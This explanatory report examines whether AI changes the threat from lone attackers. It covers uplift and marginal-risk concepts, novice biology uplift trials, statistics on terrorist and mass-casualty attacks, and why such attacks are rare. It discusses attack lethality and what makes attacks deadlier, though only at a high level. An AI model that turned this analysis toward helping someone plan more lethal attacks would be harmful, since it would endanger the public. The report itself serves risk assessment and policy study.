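# Does AI change the threat from individuals who can get hold of destructive tools?

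## What is being compared when people ask whether AI changes the threat?

A lone actor is a person who plans and carries out an attack alone, without direction from an organisation. Such a person can buy a cheap drone, download someone else's hacking tools, or damage unguarded infrastructure. None of this requires artificial intelligence (AI), and all of it was possible before chatbots became common in late 2022. The question is what AI adds to what such a person could already do.

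People give very different answers, partly because they are comparing different things. They may be thinking of a stabbing or an engineered virus, and they may judge the threat by what a chatbot can explain or by what the police have recorded.

### The terms

Researchers disagree about whether "lone" attackers can include pairs and trios. Bakker and de Roy van Zuijdewijn (2015), in *Lone-Actor Terrorism*, describe a workshop in The Hague where some participants wanted to exclude them because people in a group push each other towards violence. Others cared more about detection, and a pair who tell nobody else may be about as hard to find as one person. The workshop's working definition included small cells. Here "lone" means one person, though official statistics often combine individuals and small cells.

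Offensive capability is the means and skill to injure people or damage property or systems, whether physical or digital. Propensity is how likely a person with that capability is to attempt an attack.

The baseline is the level of threat against which one measures AI's effect. Unless stated otherwise, it is the level of threat in a world without modern AI. People dispute whether the baseline should include AI systems already on the market, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, treats the question as open.

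Uplift is the increase in what a given person can do with AI, compared with the same person using the best other means. It therefore depends heavily on how good those other means are. If a chatbot explains something that a search engine would have turned up in ten minutes, the uplift is about ten minutes. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, measure uplift by dividing how well people perform with AI by how well they perform with search engines and other ordinary tools. A ratio of 1 means that AI gave no help. If people could not do the task at all without AI, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the case needs the closest scrutiny.

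Not everyone uses the word this way. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), researchers at RAND, an American think tank, apply it to any gain in human performance from AI, while the UK's AI safety institute links it to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for one model version's improvement over another, a comparison that doesn't involve people.

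Marginal risk is the risk that a technology or a particular model adds to the baseline. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, applied the idea to open-weight models, which anyone can download, run privately and alter. They asked how much risk these models add beyond closed models and older technology such as web search, and found that most past studies of misuse had not measured it. Marginal risk can differ from uplift, because uplift is a gain in a person's ability, and risk also depends on what that person wants to do. A chatbot could add more risk by giving a modest uplift to one trained and determined attacker than by giving a large uplift to a million students who would never hurt anybody.

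The comparison also depends on who gets the help. AI might raise the floor, which is what an unskilled attacker can manage, or the ceiling, which is the worst that the most skilled can do. For biological and chemical weapons, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a continuing debate over whether AI mainly makes experts more efficient or makes such weapons accessible to novices. Safety tests often don't specify which kind of attacker they assume. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) argues that before testing a model, developers should write down the attacker they have in mind, including that person's technical skill, prior knowledge, money and time. Otherwise, two uplift figures may refer to quite different attackers.

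### Three kinds of AI

"AI" covers products that have little in common for the purposes of this question. A chatbot gives advice, such as explanations, plans and help finding a mistake, but the person still has to buy the materials, do the physical work and be there in person.

An agent is an AI system that uses tools, creates files and works through long tasks on a computer with little human oversight. In an attack that takes place entirely on computers, an agent can carry out steps that a chatbot could only describe, and it can repeat them many times.

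AI can also mean software that steers machines, for instance by keeping a drone on course or picking out an object in a camera image. This software may contain no language model. Brookings' *Cascading chaos*, a commentary from a 2022 series on armed groups, borrows the political scientist Michael Horowitz's comparison, in which AI is more like the combustion engine or electricity than like a tank. It improves machines that already exist, such as drones, which had spread among armed groups without it.

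An argument about one of these products may not apply to the others. For example, a chatbot's refusal to answer a dangerous question does not affect a drone's guidance software, and an agent that can break into a computer network cannot physically handle lab materials.

### Attempts, success and damage

A simple formula makes it easier to see where AI could matter:

**expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × damage per success**

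"Expected" here means an average over many imagined years. The number of attempts depends on how many people are willing to attack and how often each of them tries. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, separate those two numbers because AI could tempt new people to attack or let the same people attack more often. They estimate each part first without AI and then with it. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), provides the numbers for cyberattacks.

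AI can affect every factor. A chatbot that corrects a beginner's errors raises the chance of success. An agent that runs day and night raises the number of attempts, and better guidance might raise the damage. Defenders can also use AI to reduce the same factors. The "offence-defence balance" is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to prevent or limit the attack.

Because the factors multiply, small changes compound. Take two cases, with numbers invented for the purpose.

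| Invented case | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Deaths per success | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attacks, no AI | 10 | 0.2 | 5 | 10 |
| Ordinary attacks, with AI | 10 | 0.3 | 6 | 18 |
| Catastrophic weapon, no AI | 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| Catastrophic weapon, chance tripled | 1 | 3 in 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 30 |
| Catastrophic weapon, chance multiplied by 100 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

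In the ordinary case, AI makes success 50% more likely and each success 20% more deadly. Together, these changes raise expected deaths by 80%, from 10 to 18 a year. There would still be some reason to say that AI makes little difference in this country, because the attacks are of the same kind as before and a year with 18 deaths would not have been strange without AI. Raising the chance of success alone could at most multiply expected deaths by five, because attackers already succeed one time in five.

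The catastrophic weapon also starts at ten expected deaths a year, but its risk has far more room to grow. Its chance of success is so small that a hundredfold increase would raise it to only one in a thousand. Nearly every attempt would still fail, but the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year. So the same AI, in the same country, can make little difference to the threat from ordinary attacks and a large difference to the threat from the catastrophic weapon.

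The arithmetic does not show that the catastrophic case is real. If the starting chance is one in ten million rather than one in 100,000, the expected toll is 0.1 deaths a year, and multiplying that by 100 only brings it to ten. Much of the disagreement about AI and weapons of mass destruction is about the starting chance and the multiplier, and nobody can look up either number.

Percentages mislead here for the same reason. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. Uplift ratios have the same problem, since a fivefold uplift could mean a rise from one chance in ten to one in two, or from one in a billion to five in a billion.

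The factors can also move in opposite directions. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which models cyberattacks, assumes that AI draws less skilled people to the hardest kinds of intrusion and that most of them fail. Suppose, in the invented ordinary case, that AI brings in ten new attackers who succeed 5% of the time, while the original ten now succeed 30% of the time. The average success rate falls from 20% to 17.5%, but the number of successful attacks rises from 2 a year to 3.5. Looking only at the success rate would therefore give the false impression that attackers had become less of a problem.

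### Tests, trials and counts

Evidence about AI and attacks comes in three main kinds, and they measure different parts of the formula.

A capability test measures what a model can do by itself, by scoring its answers to a set of problems. Bengio and colleagues cite a test on which OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of experts at finding faults in virology laboratory procedures. That result doesn't show whether a beginner would know what to ask, notice a wrong answer or manage the work by hand. Red-teaming, in which experts try to get harmful output from a model, has a similar gap. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that these exercises usually stop once the harmful text appears and rarely check what the same person could have found with a web search.

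A trial with human participants comes closer to measuring uplift, because it compares people who have AI with people who have only the internet. But two trials published in February 2026 show that the result depends heavily on the task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to work on at a computer for up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. The models working alone often did better than the novices who had AI, so the novices were not using the models to their full ability.

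Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 novices into a real laboratory for eight weeks. The tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. Tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can hardly get from written instructions, is probably part of the explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

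The laboratory result does not rule out uplift, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both trials also used models from 2025, which newer ones have surpassed.

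Neither trial measured an attacker's overall chance of success. The laboratory volunteers had a fully equipped workplace, got their materials from a stock list and had no reason to hide. A real attacker would also have to set up a workplace, obtain materials and avoid detection. No trial of this sort can measure propensity, because the participants are paid volunteers with no wish to hurt anybody.

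A count of real attacks does reflect propensity, along with everything else that helps or stops an attacker. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) lists 45 terrorist attacks in the EU in 2025, reported by ten member states. Most attacks and plots involved lone actors or small cells using fairly simple methods. The count depends on what each country classes as terrorism, and the total alone cannot show which attacks would have happened, or succeeded, without AI.

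Counts are also slow to show a change. In the invented ordinary case, AI raises the average from two successful attacks a year to three. But even without AI, about one year in three would have three or more by chance, so it would take many years of records to be confident that the average had changed.

Counting successful attacks is nearly useless for measuring the risk from the catastrophic weapon. Suppose AI has multiplied the yearly chance of success by 100, to one in 1,000. There would still be a 97% chance of seeing no success in thirty years. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the risk, but the limit is loose. Thirty years without a success is strong evidence against a yearly chance of one in ten, but it does not let us distinguish one in 1,000 from one in 100,000. In the invented example, that is the difference between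 1,000 expected deaths a year and ten.

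## How much harm could one person already do without AI?

One person working without AI can kill more than a hundred people, and a few have done it. They used fire, explosives, guns and vehicles. The table lists some of the worst cases, with death tolls that exclude the attackers.

| Attack | Means | People killed | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy Land social club, New York, 1990 | Arson | 87 | One |
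| Oklahoma City, US, 1995 | Truck bomb | 168 | One, with an accomplice in the preparation |
| Port Arthur, Australia, 1996 | Firearms | 35 | One |
| Daegu underground railway, South Korea, 2003 | Arson | 192 | One |
| Oslo and Utøya, Norway, 2011 | Bomb, then firearms | 77 | One |
| Germanwings Flight 9525, France, 2015 | Airliner | 149 | One |
| Nice, France, 2016 | Truck | 86 | One, though a court later convicted associates |
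| Las Vegas, US, 2017 | Firearms | 60 | One |

Some of these figures differ from the ones people usually quote. The often-quoted Germanwings toll of 150 includes the co-pilot who crashed the plane. Older accounts of the Las Vegas shooting give 58 deaths, but two of the wounded died years later.

Technical skill explains little of the difference between these death tolls. The Norwegian attacker's bomb killed eight people in Oslo, and he then killed 69 more in a shooting on the island of Utøya. The man who set fire to the train in Daegu needed no expertise, yet more people died there than in Oklahoma City, partly because the railway handled the fire badly.

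Deaths are the easiest measure of harm to compare across decades, though a hacker or a saboteur can do enormous damage without hurting anyone.

### Has technology raised the maximum?

In *Myth of the Lone Villain*, an undated essay on his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly proposes a "theorem" that "the power of an individual to kill others has not increased over time." He asked weapons experts how many people one person could kill with various weapons, and their answers stayed in the hundreds for both old and new methods. He could not recall any crime in which one person acting alone had killed thousands, but he says he had not searched the news archives, and he asks readers for counterexamples.

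His explanation is that killing very large numbers of people is complicated, so it takes many people working together. The more people an attacker has to recruit, the more of them may refuse or interfere. To support this, he divides the deaths in larger attacks by the number of people involved. The 19 hijackers of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people, or roughly 150 each, and fewer if one includes the planners. The atomic bombs killed between 100,000 and 400,000 people, but the Manhattan Project employed 130,000, so there were roughly one to three deaths per participant.

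Kelly's comparison is uneven because it counts the people who built the bombs but not the people who built the airliners. If we count only those who carried out the attack, the 12 men aboard the plane that bombed Hiroshima killed more than 5,000 people each, even on low estimates of the toll. So the ratio mostly measures how many people it took to make the machine, not how much one person could do with a powerful machine that already exists.

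Airliners are the best test of how much harm one person could already do, because thousands of people cooperate to build and run them but only one or two fly them. Besides Germanwings, another example is EgyptAir Flight 990, which crashed off the US coast in 1999 with 217 people on board. American investigators blamed the relief first officer, while the Egyptian authorities blamed a mechanical fault. An Associated Press report in the San Mateo Daily Journal (2026) describes flight data suggesting that somebody deliberately brought down a China Eastern jet in 2022, killing all 132 people aboard. China had not published its final report on the crash at the time.

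The Air India crash of June 2025 killed 260 people, 19 of them on the ground, but nobody has established that it was deliberate. According to Xinhua's *Indian gov't says no defects found in fuel switch* (2026), the government told parliament in July 2026 that investigators had so far found no defect in the fuel switches' locking mechanism and were still investigating.

Even if all of these crashes were deliberate, the death tolls would be in the hundreds, which fits Kelly's observation. The limit in these cases comes mainly from how many people the aircraft carries. The pilot needs no accomplices, because the airline has already done the recruiting, training and engineering for other reasons. Kelly considers this route and argues that societies notice when a technology could kill on a large scale and restrict where people may build, store and use it. That seems broadly right, but it depends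 on how well societies protect themselves, and it could stop being true for some future machine.

I would separate his historical observation from his theorem. The observation is correct, because none of the cases above comes near a thousand deaths. The maximum was plausibly already in the hundreds a century ago. An accidental fire in a Chicago theatre killed 602 people in 1903, more than any attack in the table, and an arsonist could have started a fire like it. But past attacks are weak evidence of how much harm one person could do, especially when the worst cases are so rare.

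### Most attacks kill few people or none

The table contains only extreme cases, so it gives a misleading picture of the usual attack. Most terrorist attacks kill nobody. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026) counts 1,449 attacks and 990 deaths in Western countries since 2007, or about two deaths for every three attacks. Worldwide, it counts 2,944 attacks and 5,582 deaths in 2025, an average of just under two deaths per attack.

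Death tolls vary widely around those averages. The 20 deadliest attacks of 2025 were less than 1% of all attacks but caused 1,284 deaths, or 23% of the total. In the West, two attacks caused just over half of the year's 57 deaths. A truck attack in New Orleans killed 14 people, and a father and son shot 15 people dead at Bondi Beach in Sydney.

Deaths in attacks follow what statisticians call a heavy-tailed distribution. Very large attacks are rare, but they are much more common than you would guess from ordinary ones, and a few of them account for much of the total. Wealth is also heavy-tailed. If one of a thousand adults is a billionaire, that person may own more than everybody else combined. Height is not, since the tallest of a thousand adults might be a third taller than average, and leaving that person out would hardly change the average.

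Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used this pattern to ask whether the attacks of 11 September were a freak event. They took 13,274 deadly attacks from around the world between 1968 and 2007. About 8% of deadly attacks killed ten people or more. Above that size, the tolls fitted a curve called a power law, in which

**chance of killing at least x people ∝ x^(−1.4)**

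An attack ten times as large is about 25 times as rare, and there is no size at which the odds suddenly drop. Of the attacks that kill at least ten people, about one in 25 would kill at least 100, and about one in 630 at least 1,000.

To estimate the chance of an attack as large as the one on New York on 11 September, they first removed that attack from the data. They then drew thousands of random samples from the remaining attacks, fitted a curve to each, and averaged the results. The power law gave a chance of about one in 37,000 that any given deadly attack would be that large. Across more than 13,000 deadly attacks, that adds up to a 30% chance of at least one. Other curves that fitted the data about equally well gave 11% and 19%, and a more flexible version of the power law gave 35%.

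The attacks of 11 September 2001 matter for Kelly's argument because no other attack in the same data killed more than about 500 people. Somebody looking at those records the day before could have said, correctly, that no terrorist attack had ever killed a thousand people, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that none could.

A technology that made attacks more frequent would make a catastrophe more likely, even if it gave nobody a better weapon. Clauset and Woodard forecast a 4–12% chance of another attack of that size somewhere in the world between 2012 and 2021 if there were about 400 deadly attacks a year, and a 19–46% chance if there were about 2,000. This assumes that the extra attacks would be as dangerous as the existing ones. The increase would be smaller if most of the new attackers were incompetent.

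These numbers warrant caution because the method assumes that attacks are independent and all follow one distribution that doesn't change over time, although attackers copy each other and wars begin and end. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, the journal's introduction to the paper, reports that other statisticians questioned this assumption and how the paper modelled extreme events.

The data also mix attacks by lone actors with attacks by armed groups. The tail for people acting alone might drop off long before 3,000 deaths, and we can't tell where from the worldwide curve. Chemical and biological attacks, such as the anthrax letters of 2001, had been rare at every size, so we can learn little from the data about how bad they could get.

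Still, the pattern persisted for forty years while weapons, organisations and international politics changed, and Clauset and Woodard got similar results when they used only attacks from before 1999. New technology in that period did not obviously change how often large attacks happened relative to small ones.

### How common are attacks?

Rose Hadshar (2022), in *How big are risks from non-state actors?*, used the Global Terrorism Database to calculate how often terrorist attacks happen. Between 2010 and 2019, there were about 10,600 attacks a year worldwide, or 1.45 per million people. Western countries had 274 a year, or 0.3 per million people.

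These rates depend heavily on the database. The Institute for Economics & Peace, which uses a different one, counted 1,449 attacks in the West since 2007, or only 76 a year. It counted 53 in 2025, which would be one attack for every 17 million people in a Western population of about 900 million. A large part of the gap between the rates must come from the databases, since even the institute's peak year, 2017, had only 176 attacks, though terrorism may also have declined since the 2010s.

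Neither rate measures how many people are willing to attack, because one group can carry out dozens of attacks, an attack can involve dozens of people, and the police stop some plots before they become attacks. Most attacks are also not attempts to kill as many people as possible. Hadshar points out that groups such as the IRA had political goals that they could not have achieved if everyone had died. Attempts at mass killing must be far rarer than terrorism, though nobody seems to have a good figure for how often they happen.

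In another way the rates are too low, because terrorism databases generally include only attacks with a political, religious or social motive. The men who set the Happy Land and Daegu fires, the Port Arthur gunman and the Germanwings co-pilot had no such motive, and investigators never found a clear one for the Las Vegas shooting. Five of the eight attacks in the table, including the deadliest, would not normally count as terrorism. The Germanwings crash killed more people than the worst terrorist attack anywhere in 2025, in which a jihadist group killed about 120 soldiers in Burkina Faso.

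Within any one database, the frequency of attacks is low and fairly well measured. The severity of the worst attack in the next decade is much harder to predict, because it depends on a handful of events. If a country's deaths from terrorism rise from two one year to 90 the next, the cause could be a single man with a truck rather than a new technology.

Published averages need the same caution. By the Institute for Economics & Peace's own counts, the lethality of Western attacks rose slightly, from 0.8 deaths per attack in 2017 (146 deaths in 176 attacks) to 1.1 in 2025. Without the Bondi Beach attack, it would have been about the same in both years. Yet the institute states that lethality fell over this period, from about 3.5 deaths per attack to just over one.

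### Are lone attackers deadlier than groups?

Lone actors have carried out 93% of fatal terrorist attacks in the West since 2021, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *GTI 2026 Press Release* (2026). The full index reports that they were three times as likely as groups of two or more plotters to carry out an attack successfully.

Groups get caught more often because plotters who talk to each other give the police something to intercept, so neither figure means that one person is more capable than a group. The data probably also overstate the success rate for lone actors, because a person who considers an attack, tells nobody and gives up leaves no trace, while a group that gives up may well have had an informant in it.

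The 93% is also a share of attacks, and the share of deaths can be quite different. The two men at Bondi Beach caused about a quarter of the West's terrorism deaths in 2025. The West accounts for only about 1% of terrorism deaths worldwide. Armed groups carried out the 20 deadliest attacks that year, all in parts of Africa where such groups can gather dozens of fighters and attack a village or an army base.

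A fair comparison of lone attackers with others has to look at people in the same country who all meant to kill. Turner, Chermak and Freilich (2021), in *Attacks from lone terrorists in the US are more severe*, tried to do this with 230 extremist attacks in the US that had killed at least one person. They compared lone actors with people who acted with others but had no clear group, members of informal groups, and people directed by a formal organisation. They also repeated the comparison without 11 September, without Oklahoma City, and without both, so that one enormous attack could not decide the result.

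| Type of attacker | Deaths per lone-actor death | Deaths and injuries per lone-actor casualty |
|---|---|---|
| Lone actor | 1 | 1 |
| With others, no clear group | 0.4 | Just over 0.2 |
| Informal group | Just over 0.6 | About 0.3 |
| Formal organisation | Just over 0.6 | About 0.3 |

Across all 230 attacks, lone actors were deadlier in every comparison, but most of the differences in deaths were marginal. The difference was much clearer when Turner and colleagues also counted the injured.

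The comparison is narrower than it looks. It includes only attacks in which somebody died, so it can't show whether individuals or groups are more likely to succeed in killing. It also adjusts for the type of weapon and the number of attackers, which makes sense if the aim is to isolate the effect of acting alone. But a group's expected advantage comes mainly from having better weapons and more people, so the adjustment removes much of it.

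The study does show that, in the US, attackers who kill do not need an organisation behind them to hurt a lot of people. Large organisations have an advantage in the deadliest attacks. The September 11 attacks took 19 hijackers, and a network that paid for and trained them, to kill nearly 3,000 people in one morning, and no lone attacker has come close to that number.

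## If destruction is already easy, why is it rare?

Anyone who can drive could kill people with a car, yet hardly anybody does it on purpose. The reason matters because AI changes the threat only if it weakens whatever stops people from attacking. A chatbot that gave good instructions could cause a disaster if a thousand people wanted to attack and lacked only instructions, but it would change very little if they already had instructions and didn't want to use them.

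There are five common explanations: few people want to attack, killing is often not the aim, attackers are incompetent, they prefer simple methods, and either fear of death or prison deters them or the police stop them first. A shortage of willing people would explain why there are so few attacks, while incompetence would mainly explain why most attacks kill few people.

### Few people want to

In RAND's *Why Aren't There More Terrorist Attacks Like the One in London?* (2017), written after the London Bridge attack that June, terrorism researcher Brian Michael Jenkins roughly estimated how many people jihadist attacks in the US could have killed. He started from polls in which 5% of American Muslims expressed a favourable view of violent jihadists, which gave him a notional pool of about 60,000 men. Jihadist attacks in the US since 11 September 2001 had killed an average of five people each,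 so if everyone in the pool had carried out one such attack, 300,000 people would have died.

In nearly 16 years, 25 homegrown jihadists had carried out attacks, killing fewer than 100 people. That is one attacker for every 2,400 people in the pool, or about 0.04%. (The commentary's own percentage is about a hundred times too low.) Jenkins's main explanation is that approving of violence is very different from being willing to commit it. Most people who watch jihadist propaganda go no further, partly because the internet lets them feel involved without leaving home.

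The size of Jenkins's pool is uncertain. A favourable answer to a pollster is weak evidence of anything, and when only 5% of people give that answer, a few who misunderstood the question can distort the result. The count of 25 attackers also leaves out everyone the police stopped. START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), from a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, includes plots that failed. It counts 121 plots between 1993 and 2017. Two thirds of them involved one person and another sixth involved two. Even if the average was two people per plot, that makes only about 240 plotters, or one for every 250 people in the pool, and over a longer period. So arrests might explain a factor of ten in the gap between attackers and sympathisers, but most of the sympathisers never started a plot that anyone knows of.

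More people are willing to kill than the rarity of terrorist attacks suggests. START also points out that the US has had fewer than 25 terrorist attacks in many recent years, but about 13,000 homicides a year. The wish to kill strangers in large numbers does seem to be scarce, but it is more common in some places than others. The Soufan Center's *25 Years After 9/11* (2026) cites US intelligence figures of 15,000 to 28,000 people in al-Qaeda worldwide and another 12,000 to 18,000 in the Islamic State. Many of them live in countries with wars or insurgencies. The wish to kill on this scale can therefore become much more common when circumstances change, without any new technology.

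### Killing is often not the aim

Europol counted 22 completed terrorist attacks in the EU in 2025. They killed six people in total, and half of the attacks hurt nobody. Left-wing and anarchist attackers carried out 11 of the 22, mainly against buildings and vehicles.

In *Terrorism Is Not Effective*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern makes a more ambitious version of this argument, about attackers who do kill. Some mass murderers with no organisation behind them have killed dozens of people with ordinary weapons and very little preparation. Terrorist groups have spent months or years on elaborate bombings and hijackings, most of which killed few people. One group might overlook easier and deadlier methods out of stupidity or fanaticism. But almost all groups have overlooked them for a very long time, so Gwern infers that a high death toll cannot be what they want most.

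An alternative explanation is that terrorists want spectacular attacks, which make better propaganda. *Why Aren't There More Terrorist Attacks?*, a 2010 essay by the security writer Bruce Schneier, makes roughly this case. It argues that the attacks of 11 September had raised expectations, so small attacks no longer impressed a jihadist group's supporters. Later events undercut the argument. By 2017, as Jenkins notes, both al-Qaeda and the Islamic State were urging followers to carry out whatever attacks were within easy reach. Gwern also doubts the theory, because the anthrax letters of 2001 killed only five people and still frightened the whole US.

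Gwern's preferred explanation is that people become terrorists for company and status, and that years of solitary, disciplined preparation would make it less rewarding. The political scientist Max Abrahms has a similar theory. According to the summary of it in Schneier on Security's *The Seven Habits of Highly Ineffective Terrorists*, recruits usually have friends or relatives in the group, often can't describe its political goals, and often join several groups with incompatible aims.

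Readers on the forum LessWrong raised some good objections to *Terrorism is not about Terror*, Gwern's companion essay. People who only want company could go to the pub, at much less risk of dying. The wish for company is also universal, so it can't explain why some societies have far more terrorism than others. And it's an odd explanation for lone actors, who have no comrades. It may still apply to some of them, since Europol describes online networks whose members commit violence largely to win status and recognition from one another.

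Gwern's comparison is also skewed because it sets mass murderers from a list ranked by number of victims against terrorist attacks in general, which makes the mass murderers look deadlier. Ordinary attacks with simple weapons usually kill few people too. Jenkins found that vehicle attacks, excluding Nice, killed about five people on average, and nine of the EU's 22 completed attacks in 2025 were by lone actors with blades. So attackers have neglected easy ways to kill dozens of people less than Gwern suggests, because the easy methods usually kill fewer.

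Still, many attackers clearly care about things other than the number of deaths. In CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian point out that even the Islamic State has supporters whom it would not want to harm with a biological weapon. Byman and Subrahmanian worry more about cults and about people whom the FBI calls nihilistic violent extremists. Many of these extremists want mass casualties, and they have no supporters to lose.

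### Attackers are incompetent

The shoe bomber of 2001, the underwear bomber of 2009 and the Times Square bomber of 2010 each got a bomb to his target, but none of the bombs went off properly. Schneier argues that films make such plots look much easier than they are. It is hard to bring together people, materials and a plan without making a mistake.

START's figures only weakly support this explanation. Only 16 of the 121 American plots went wrong, even partly, because of something the plotters did, such as a technical error or a change of mind. Somebody intervened in 99 plots. Of the 22 in which nobody did, 15 succeeded completely, one succeeded partly and six failed. A plot counts as a success if the attackers did what they had planned, however many people died. Europol's figures for 2025 look similar, with 22 completed attacks, 20 foiled and only three failed.

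However, these counts probably understate incompetence. The police stopped many plotters before they could make a technical mistake. Plots that went ahead were also more often shootings, while the foiled ones were more often bombings, which take more skill. And clumsy plotters are easier to catch, so incompetence may have exposed some of the 99 foiled plots.

Michael Kenney's work helps explain why instructions alone don't make people competent. He spent five months in Britain and Spain interviewing militants, police officers and intelligence analysts. In the National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010), he distinguishes *techne*, technical knowledge that someone can write down as steps, from *métis*, tacit knowledge that varies from place to place.

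Education doesn't make up for a lack of practical skill. The men behind the failed car bombings in London and Glasgow in 2007 included doctors, but they lacked the bomb-making skill of the less educated men who had killed 52 people in London two years earlier. Combat experience doesn't transfer well either. Al-Qaeda originally wanted two veteran fighters to be pilots in the September 11 attacks, but they struggled even to rent a flat in California, let alone learn English and train as pilots. Al-Qaeda replaced them with men who had lived in Germany for years and knew how to get by in the West.

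Kenney's *Beyond the Internet* (2010) argues that online manuals had been less useful to terrorists than people feared because the internet is good at spreading techne (abstract technical knowledge) but bad at spreading métis (practical skill learned through experience). A chatbot is somewhere between a manual and a teacher, because it can respond when a user describes what went wrong. Kenney was writing long before such systems existed, so we can't judge from his findings how much that helps. In the 2026 laboratory trial, a lack of hands-on skill still seemed to be an obstacle for the novices who had AI.

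Incompetence also doesn't explain why simple attacks are so rare. Attacking pedestrians with a vehicle or a knife takes little skill. Someone who gives up on a difficult bomb plot could still do that, but hardly anyone does.

### A test: Boston and Oklahoma City, San Bernardino and Paris

Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, thinks competence makes an enormous difference. He compares two pairs of attacks in *Overlooking the obvious* (Breaking Defense, September 2026).

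| Less deadly attack | Deaths | Deadlier attack | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Marathon, 2013 | 5 | Oklahoma City, 1995 | 168 |
| San Bernardino, 2015 | 14 | Paris, 2015 | 130 |

Brobst attributes the difference within each pair largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, and argues that AI can help with all three. If he is right, AI could turn attacks like those on the left into attacks like those on the right.

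The comparison between San Bernardino and Paris is the weaker of the two, because the number of attackers was so different. A married couple carried out the San Bernardino shooting. In Paris, about ten men organised by the Islamic State attacked several places on the same evening with guns and explosive vests. The Paris attackers killed about 13 people each and the San Bernardino couple killed seven each, so most of the ninefold difference in deaths disappears once we divide by the number of attackers. A chatbot can't supply more people who are prepared to die. It can help with planning, and better planning may explain some of the remaining difference, but the Paris group also had more weapons, and some of its members had been in Syria with the Islamic State.

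Boston and Oklahoma City make a better comparison because two men were behind each attack, but the weapons were very different. The Oklahoma City bomb weighed thousands of pounds and brought down part of an occupied building. The Boston bombs were small and went off in the street, close to medical staff already there for the race. They killed three people, and Brobst's figure of five includes two police officers who died as a result of the manhunt.

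Brobst attributes the difference to "superior access to information." But by his own account, both pairs of men had written instructions. The Boston bombers used an al-Qaeda magazine, and the Oklahoma City bombers used manuals and a novel. The Oklahoma City bombers also had military training, which is closer to Kenney's practical skill than to anything one can look up, and they had to obtain and move a very large amount of material. AI could help someone organise that work, but the person would still have to do it without arousing suspicion.

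These four attacks were chosen because their death tolls were so different, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference came from knowledge rather than other factors. The man who attacked Oslo and Utøya had the same knowledge all day, yet his shooting killed far more people than his bomb. The pairs do show that the gap in deaths between a small attack and a very large one is wide enough that closing even part of it with AI would matter.

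### Attackers prefer simple, proven means

Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks over the past decade, according to Byman and Subrahmanian. They argue that terrorist groups are conservative, preferring dependable weapons such as guns, because failure does them so much harm. A new type of bomb that doesn't explode wastes money and embarrasses the group, and testing it beforehand gives the authorities more chances to notice.

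In *Power to the People*, the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin lists the features that make a new technology attractive to terrorists. According to the list, as quoted in a review published by the American Physical Society, the technology must be accessible, simple to use, easy to carry and conceal, effective, and useful for more than one thing. It is usually an off-the-shelf product that people can combine with other new products, rather than the latest invention. A review from Air University Press adds that it should be cheap.

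A chatbot meets most of these criteria. It is cheap, anyone can use it, and people already have it on their phones for other reasons. It may not meet the effectiveness criterion, because it doesn't injure anyone by itself and its advice may add little for a person who already has a method that works. AI built into a product that can cause injury, such as a drone, might meet all the criteria.

This explanation has two weaknesses. First, Byman and Subrahmanian mostly describe organisations, which have a reputation, members and safe houses to protect. A lone actor has none of these and may be more willing to try something strange. Second, caution can disappear quickly once somebody shows that a new method works. Valens Global's *VNSAs as Deadly Early Adopters* (2021), on violent non-state actors, describes a "breakthrough" stage at which a group's success rate with a technology improves sharply.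 Companies and governments then develop countermeasures, with uncertain results. So a long record of simple attacks is poor evidence that attackers will ignore a technology that has only just become reliable.

A preference for simple methods also can't explain why attacks are rare. If simple methods work, we would expect people who want to attack to use them more often.

### Attackers fear death or capture, or the police stop them

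In *Suicide Is the Gating Item That Prevents Most Cases of Small-Scale Terror* (Mother Jones, 2016), Kevin Drum argues that small-scale terror is rare because few people are willing to die or spend the rest of their lives in prison. Weapons are easy to buy in the US, but even among extreme jihadists, few will give up their lives, so an organisation saves those few for its most important attacks. Gwern similarly argues that someone prepared to sacrifice everything could do a great deal of damage, but almost everyone values comfort and staying alive.

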